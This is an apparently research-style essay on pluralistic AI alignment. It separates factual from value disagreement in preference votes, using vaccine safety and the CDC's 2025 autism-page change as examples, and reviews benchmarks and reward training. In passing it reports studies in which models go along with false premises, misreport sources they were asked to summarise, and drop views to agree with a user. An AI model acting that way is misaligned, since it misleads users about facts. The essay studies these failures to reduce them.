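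Konya and colleagues' method, which scores an answer by how the group that likes it least rates it, would also choose the second note. Both methods reward agreement between people who usually disagree. When such people accept the same correction, shared political bias is a less likely explanation, so the correction deserves some trust, though they can still share a mistake. An accurate note can also fail because one side dislikes it, which is most likely on the subjects where a correction matters most. A developer could use these notes as warnings. If opposing sides both endorse a correction to one of the assistant's answers, staff should check that answer again. The absence of such a note is not evidence that the answer is right.

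### When the official source is in dispute

Many people would leave the question of vaccine safety to a government health agency. On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* (Rudy, 2025) reports that the agency now says this statement isn't based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link between infant vaccines and autism. The agency also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

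ABC News notes that the new text on the CDC's page matches earlier claims by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. His department told the network that the page now reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed above text that contradicted it. The next day, medical and patient groups said in the *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) that more than 25 years of research around the world had disproven a link between vaccines and autism. Autism researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* no longer trusted the agency's website.

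The CDC's new argument depends on the words "not ruled out". In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) pointed out how hard it is to prove that something has no effect. His example was a claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. No study can exclude every possible harm, however small, so an opponent of apple juice can always say the danger has not been ruled out.

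Studies can show how large an undetected effect could be. A 2019 Danish study by Anders Hviid and colleagues covered 657,461 children, about 1 percent of whom had an autism diagnosis. The rate among children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was 0.93 times the rate among the others, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.02. Even the top of that range would mean only about two extra cases per 10,000 children. Children usually get this vaccine after their first birthday, so the study doesn't cover every infant vaccine. A 2025 Danish study of about 1.2 million children compared exposure to aluminum, an ingredient in several vaccines for younger babies. Children who had received more of it did not have a higher rate of autism.

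An assistant can therefore tell a parent that large studies have found no link, and how small any remaining effect would have to be. This is more informative than either version of the CDC's page. It also lets parents apply their own thresholds for acceptable risk, which they can't do with "not ruled out" because it could mean one case in ten or one in a million.

A rule to trust official sources would have made the assistant change its answer overnight. The ranking in Konya and colleagues' medical guidelines would have handled this better, because it puts medical societies and combined studies at the top and doesn't give government agencies a separate place. The clause on vaccine information helps less because it covers conflicts between journals and drug companies but not between journals and the government.

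It would be just as wrong to tell the assistant to keep an agency's older statement whenever a new one is controversial. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Researchers who studied how particles move through the air objected, and in 2021 the organization acknowledged that the virus could spread through the air. The new statement was the accurate one. The test is whether the agency changed its position because of better evidence, which an outsider can check by looking at the studies it cites.

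Little public evidence shows how AI systems have treated the CDC's change. In Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blogger who used Claude as a research assistant compared the two versions of the page and concluded that the original was accurate. But the blogger chose what to ask and publish, so the article doesn't show what assistants tell parents who ask about autism. Developers could test this by asking an assistant the same question with web search off, with it on, and with the CDC's text pasted in. If the answer changes, they can check whether the assistant is relying on a study or only on the agency's name.

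Organizers could also ask the public to vote on a rule: "When an official health body contradicts what most large studies have found, the assistant should report the body's position, describe the studies and explain which conclusion they support." Voters may judge the rule by which side they expect it to help. To find out, organizers could show a random half of them the CDC's page as an example and the other half the World Health Organization's announcement. If Democrats and Republicans support the rule about equally with either example, they probably want the assistant to follow the evidence. If support depends on the example, many of them are voting based on their opinion of the agency.

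## From a separated split to model answers and training data

Once a developer knows which parts of a vote come from beliefs and which from values, it can treat them differently in the assistant's answers and training data. The treatment depends on whether the evidence clearly supports one answer, leaves a factual question open, or can't settle the matter because people want different things. A mixed claim needs two treatments. The table applies the three response types to each case, using questions from the vaccine vote.

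| Case | Overton response | Steerable response | Distributional response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact well supported:** How often does the vaccine seriously injure a child? | The rate that the studies support, with its margin of error. False beliefs appear only as things that some people believe. | The same rate, whatever viewpoint the user requests | The same rate every time |
| **Fact open:** Would putting the warning first make parents less likely to vaccinate? | Each prediction with some evidence behind it, and how strong that evidence is | The case for the prediction the user requests, with a note that no trial has settled the question | Each prediction as often as a named group, such as pediatricians, makes it |
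| **Value split:** Should parents hear about very rare harms first? | The main positions and the reasons for them | An answer that keeps to the user's own priority | Each position as often as the public holds it |
| **Mixed claim:** Is the vaccine safe? | One rate, then the different views on whether that risk is acceptable | One rate, judged by the user's own standard | One rate every time, with verdicts in the proportions people give once they know it |

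The injury rate stays the same throughout because it doesn't depend on who is asking or how many people believe it. This is stricter than Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, under which a distributional model would repeat a false rate in proportion to the share of the public that believes it. They recognize that such a model would also repeat harmful opinions that are common, and suggest limiting it to "reasonable" answers.

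### Reasonable by evidence or by popularity

That limit may not help, because either evidence or popularity can make an answer reasonable. The two conflict when the evidence contradicts a popular answer or supports an unpopular one.

If 40 percent of the public believed that a vaccine seriously injures four children in ten, that belief would count as reasonable on popularity alone. In the early 1980s, the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers had evidence behind it but little popular support. The definition counts it as reasonable because of the evidence, but a developer who surveyed the public to find the reasonable answers would have missed it. The definition of a "correct" answer has the same weakness, and in 1975 it could have made stress the correct explanation for ulcers.

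Sorensen and colleagues' definition of the Overton window does not rule out an answer when another has much better evidence. They may have intended the window only for questions with no single established answer, which would exclude the shape of the Earth and any settled injury rate, but medical estimates are rarely conclusive. The methods they suggest for finding the window also rely mostly on popularity. A developer would survey people, group their answers, and then either poll people on which answers are reasonable or set a minimum level of support. Evidence would count only if the developer added a separate filter.

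A simple fix is to settle factual questions by evidence and value questions by popularity, with safety rules for both. The developer would split a mixed claim into its factual and value parts and apply the matching test to each.

Measures of success need the same correction. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should score an Overton response on both coverage, the share of people's views that it includes, and validity, the share of its views that people actually support. Validity penalizes a model for inventing positions, but not for including false beliefs that people do hold. If the public holds four beliefs about the injury rate and three are false, an answer that presents all four scores 100 percent on both measures, while an answer that gives only the true rate scores 25 percent on coverage.

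### Reporting a belief and asserting it

The statement "Four in ten adults think this vaccine often injures children" can be true even though the belief is false, and an assistant should be able to report it when a user wants to know what people think. Some tasks even require a model to reproduce people's mistakes. For example, a researcher who uses a model to predict survey answers needs the public's errors included. Sorensen and colleagues give predicting survey answers as one of the uses for distributional models.

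Models can fail at this in two ways. First, they sometimes answer as if a false claim were true. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on loaded political questions, which assume something false, and found that the models often went along with the assumption. For example, a parent who asks why the vaccine injures so many children might get a list of causes.

Models can also correct a claim when their job is to report it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes this to alignment training, the stage that teaches a model how to behave. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a leaflet that says the vaccine injures one child in ten. If the model writes "one in a million", it gives the right rate but misreports the leaflet. The model should give the leaflet's figure and then say that large studies contradict it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*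 calls this second step "signalling", which means pointing out when a view conflicts with the evidence or with other reasonable views.

Reporting positions accurately is harder when the source material is poor. *Polistemics* (2026) scored how well models relay the positions of political parties. When the models had good information, average scores for German parties ranged from 94 to 99 percent. When that information was missing, one model's answers about the left-wing party Die Linke scored 28 points lower than its answers about the other parties.

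Steerable responses raise a similar problem, because a group has both values and beliefs. Sorensen and colleagues consider a steered response faithful if it is consistent with the requested attribute, which can be a group or a value. A faithful answer in the voice of "parents who refuse the vaccine" would include those parents' mistakes, but one for someone who "wants to hear every serious risk first" needs none. It could begin: "You asked to hear the risks first. Large studies found that this vaccine seriously injures about one child in a million." Developers can therefore avoid most of the problem by steering with values instead of group names. Wu and Bodhwani describe the danger that a model will respond to a group's name with a stereotype, and steering with values reduces that too. If a user does want to hear from the group, perhaps for a novel or a debate class, the assistant can write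 in its voice and make clear that it is doing so.

### Three answers for a parent

In the invented example for the fixed-fact questions, 60 percent of the public voted to lead with a warning, but only 30 percent would want one if the vaccine seriously injured 1 child in a million. The disease seriously injured 1 in 100 unvaccinated children. Suppose these injury rates are right, the vaccine prevents nearly all of the injuries from the disease, and a parent asks whether the vaccine is safe for a two-year-old.

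An answer that copies the 60 to 40 split might say:

> About 60 percent of people think you should hear a warning before anything else, and many of them believe the vaccine often causes serious side effects. The other 40 percent think a warning shouldn't come first, and many of them believe serious side effects are very rare. You will have to decide which view you find more convincing.

An answer that uses the evidence-adjusted split puts the warning last, as 70 percent of the public would want:

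> Your child is much less likely to be seriously hurt with the vaccine than without it. The disease seriously injures about 1 in 100 children who don't get the vaccine, and the vaccine prevents nearly all of those injuries. Some children have a sore arm or a mild fever for a day or two. About 1 in a million has a serious side effect. If your child has a seizure or trouble breathing, they need medical help immediately.

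A third answer states the facts and then explains how the choice depends on values:

> Large studies found that the vaccine seriously injures about 1 child in a million. Without it, the disease seriously injures about 10,000 in a million, and the vaccine prevents nearly all of those injuries. If you want the lowest overall risk of serious injury, the vaccine is the better choice. Some parents would feel worse about a harm that came from their own decision than about one they failed to prevent. How much that matters is up to you, but the risks would balance only if you considered an injury from the vaccine about 10,000 times as bad as the same injury from the disease.

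The first answer may describe public opinion accurately, but it tells the parent nothing about the risk. It also leaves the parent to resolve a disagreement that the studies have already resolved. The second answer is the most practical for a quick question, but 30 percent of the public would still want the warning first, and a parent who agrees with them can't tell that someone chose the order. The third answer suits a parent who is hesitating. Without the figure of 10,000, it could make a very uneven choice look close, which would be another kind of false balance.

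A developer could also match the adjusted split across conversations by putting the warning first in 3 out of 10. There is little reason to do this when the assistant can put the warning last by default and move it for anyone who asks.

These answers are illustrations, and the comparison between them rests on reasoning that has not been tested. A developer could test the answers by showing each to a random third of a group of parents, then measuring how many could state the risk, how many thought the answer was fair, and how many had their child vaccinated.

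### Following one label through training

Most preference data consists of comparisons. Suppose ten raters compare two answers about the vaccine. Answer A opens with a warning that serious injuries are common. Answer B gives the rate as one in a million and puts the warning last. Six raters prefer A.

Reward models usually score answers so that the gap between two scores matches the odds that a rater prefers the first, which here are 6 to 4, or 1.5. The standard method of training the assistant on these scores also penalizes it for drifting away from its original behavior (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*). If the penalty has strength τ, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of giving A by 1.5^(1/τ). An assistant that started out giving A and B equally often would give A 60 percent of the time if τ were 1. With a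 weaker penalty of 0.1, the odds would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it would give A 98 percent of the time.

To prevent this, the developer could treat the ten labels as follows:

1. **Record the reasons.** Of the six who chose A, three say that serious injuries are common, two want any serious risk mentioned first, and one calls A "more honest about the danger". Of the four who chose B, two say that its figure is right, and two say that such a rare harm shouldn't come first.
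2. **Check the factual labels against the evidence.** Five labels rest on a claim about the rate, and the evidence supports B. The developer records B as accurate and A as inaccurate. The three mistaken raters no longer count as supporters of an early warning, but the developer shouldn't switch their votes to B either, because they haven't said what they would want at the true rate.
3. **Keep the spread of the value labels.** Two raters want the warning first and two want it last. The developer keeps both numbers.
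4. **Split the mixed label or set it aside.** "More honest about the danger" could refer to the rate, the order or both. If nobody can ask the rater, the label stays out of the training data.

Only four usable value labels remain. To recover the others, the developer can write two new answers that both give the correct rate and differ only in where the warning comes, and ask all ten people to compare them. This makes the comparison a fixed-fact question. If three of the ten now prefer the early warning, the odds in its favor are 3 to 7, and training will favor putting the warning last.

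Training can lose the spread even if the data keeps it. With a weak penalty, a 3 to 7 split would become "last" almost every time. That is acceptable for a default order, as long as the model also learns to change the order on request.

The developer also has to combine accuracy and preference in one training signal. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from separate written criteria with adjustable weights. Accuracy would then have its own score, but a high approval score could still make up for a false answer. Suppose accuracy is worth one point and approval up to three. A false answer that 80 percent of raters like would score 2.4, while a true one that 40 percent like would score 2.2. Giving every false answer a score of zero, however popular it is, would avoid this.

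The full procedure is only a proposal, but researchers have tested part of it. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts. When several people rated the same answer, they gave different ratings about 85 percent of the time. The researchers trained models on toxicity ratings handled in five ways, including keeping every rating and keeping only the majority rating. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than keeping only the majority rating did.

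This supports keeping disagreement in the data, but some of the gain may come from the dataset's size. Each answer had about three raters, so the full dataset was about three times as large as the majority-vote one. The ratings also don't show whether people disagreed about an answer's effects or about how bad those effects were, because "toxic", like "cruel", both describes and evaluates.

Checking factual labels by hand would be slow, so developers will want to automate it. But *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) finds that training can change which speakers' claims a model accepts as true when it checks facts. Developers can test for this by giving the checker the same claim several times, changing only the speaker's party, and confirming that the verdict stays the same.

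### Raters who reward confident mistakes

Asking raters for reasons won't catch every error, because raters often miss errors. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers, and worry that this preference works against responses that present several views. Some of it comes from Tom Hosking and colleagues, who found in 2023 that raters perceived fewer factual errors in assertive text. A rater who knows little about vaccines could easily prefer "This vaccine is dangerous" to "Studies suggest a rate of about one in a million, with some uncertainty." Developers should therefore check the facts in both answers, even when no rater mentions accuracy.

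Balance seems to reduce approval only slightly. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large US study, approval fell by less than 10 percent when people read a balanced answer instead of one that took a side. Even so, average approval from either side rarely exceeded 0.70 out of 1. Approval also doesn't measure accuracy, because an answer can please both sides by leaving out a fact that one of them dislikes.

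### Truthfulness training and political lean

If the developer trains a model to prefer true statements, the model's politics may change too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four collections of true and false statements, such as science questions and claims based on Wikipedia, using base models of three sizes for a total of 12 combinations. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

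Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean, but its cause is still unknown. The first was that the training data contained political claims. These made up about 2 percent of one collection and less than 1 percent of the others, and the lean remained after the researchers removed them. The second was writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could confuse the two. A very simple model that saw only short runs of words reproduced the lean on one collection but not on the other three.

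The lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. A model that had only learned to treat left-leaning statements as true would probably not show this pattern.

The political statements in these pairs combine facts and values, which makes the result hard to interpret. On climate change, left-leaning statements may score higher partly because more of them agree with the scientific evidence, in which case some of the measured lean is accuracy. But facts alone cannot show whether the death penalty is just, so any lean on that question comes from something else. Researchers could estimate how much of the lean is accuracy by coding the pairs as factual, mixed or value statements and measuring the lean in each group. If the lean disappeared on pure value statements, developers would have little to correct. If it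 remained, training on facts would have changed the model's apparent values, and developers should correct that change without making the model less accurate about facts.

Later work suggests that political leanings can come from earlier stages of training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political behavior correlates strongly with their training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value biases in reward models to pretraining, when the base model learns from huge amounts of text. This fits Fulay and colleagues' finding that three existing reward models leaned left without any special truthfulness training.

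Researchers also disagree about how much of the lean is real. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that it may come from tests that force models to agree or disagree. The model in that study gave neutral answers, with several perspectives, to all 84 open-ended prompts. But forced choices can't explain all of the lean, because the US study of approval used written answers and still found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models leaned liberal.

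A political lean can also affect which claims a model checks. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* found that ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements related to the AfD, a far-right German party, even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. Developers who remove factual errors from a vote should therefore compare how often they reject equally weak claims from each side.

### Training and testing Overton responses

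Ordinary alignment training moves models away from matching the distribution of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to opinion surveys, where 0 is a perfect match. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* suggests that little information is lost, because an aligned model tends to combine in one long answer what the original model would have said across several.

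Model answers can leave out many of the views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if the group holding it rated a model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Each model covered between 35 and 41 percent of viewpoints, and only 69 percent were covered by at least one of the eight.

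The result depends on the definition of coverage. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models mentioned an average of 86 percent of the relevant values in medical cases, but mentioning a value is much easier than describing a position so that the people who hold it feel represented.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage tended to look more politically slanted in another study. They compared only seven models, so this could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, developers who try to make answers look neutral may end up leaving views out.

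Fu and colleagues trained models to give Overton responses directly. Their reward gives up to 1.5 points for matching views in a reference list, up to 0.3 for making each view distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. The distinctness reward was necessary because without it, a model padded its answers to match more views. On their own test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 after training, compared with 39.2 for the much larger GPT-5.4, which was instructed to present several perspectives. However, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than all the trained models on an automated version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

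None of the reward is for accuracy. This may do little harm with their training data, which consists of moral situations and the relevant values. But if a developer used the same reward for vaccine safety, with a reference list drawn from public opinion, the model would lose points for leaving out a popular falsehood. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues deliberately chose questions that don't depend on factual recall.

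Consistency tests have a different weakness. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) has a model argue each side of a controversy and scores it highly if its position stays the same. This would reward a model that consistently defended a false claim and penalize one that argued each side on request, as a steerable model should.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, come closest to what a factual split requires. They broke comments from about 1,200 Reddit discussions into single claims and checked how many of those claims a model's answer covered. Models covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief, dropping other views to agree with the user.

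Researchers could use a codebook to label each of those claims as factual, mixed or value, and then check the factual ones. Suppose a discussion of a vaccine contains five value claims, two open predictions and three false statements. If researchers measure only coverage, an answer that presents all ten as viewpoints scores 10 out of 10, and an answer that leaves out the false statements scores 7 out of 10. If they measured coverage only for the value claims and predictions, and counted false assertions separately, both answers would score 7 out of 7 on coverage, but the first would have three errors and the second none.
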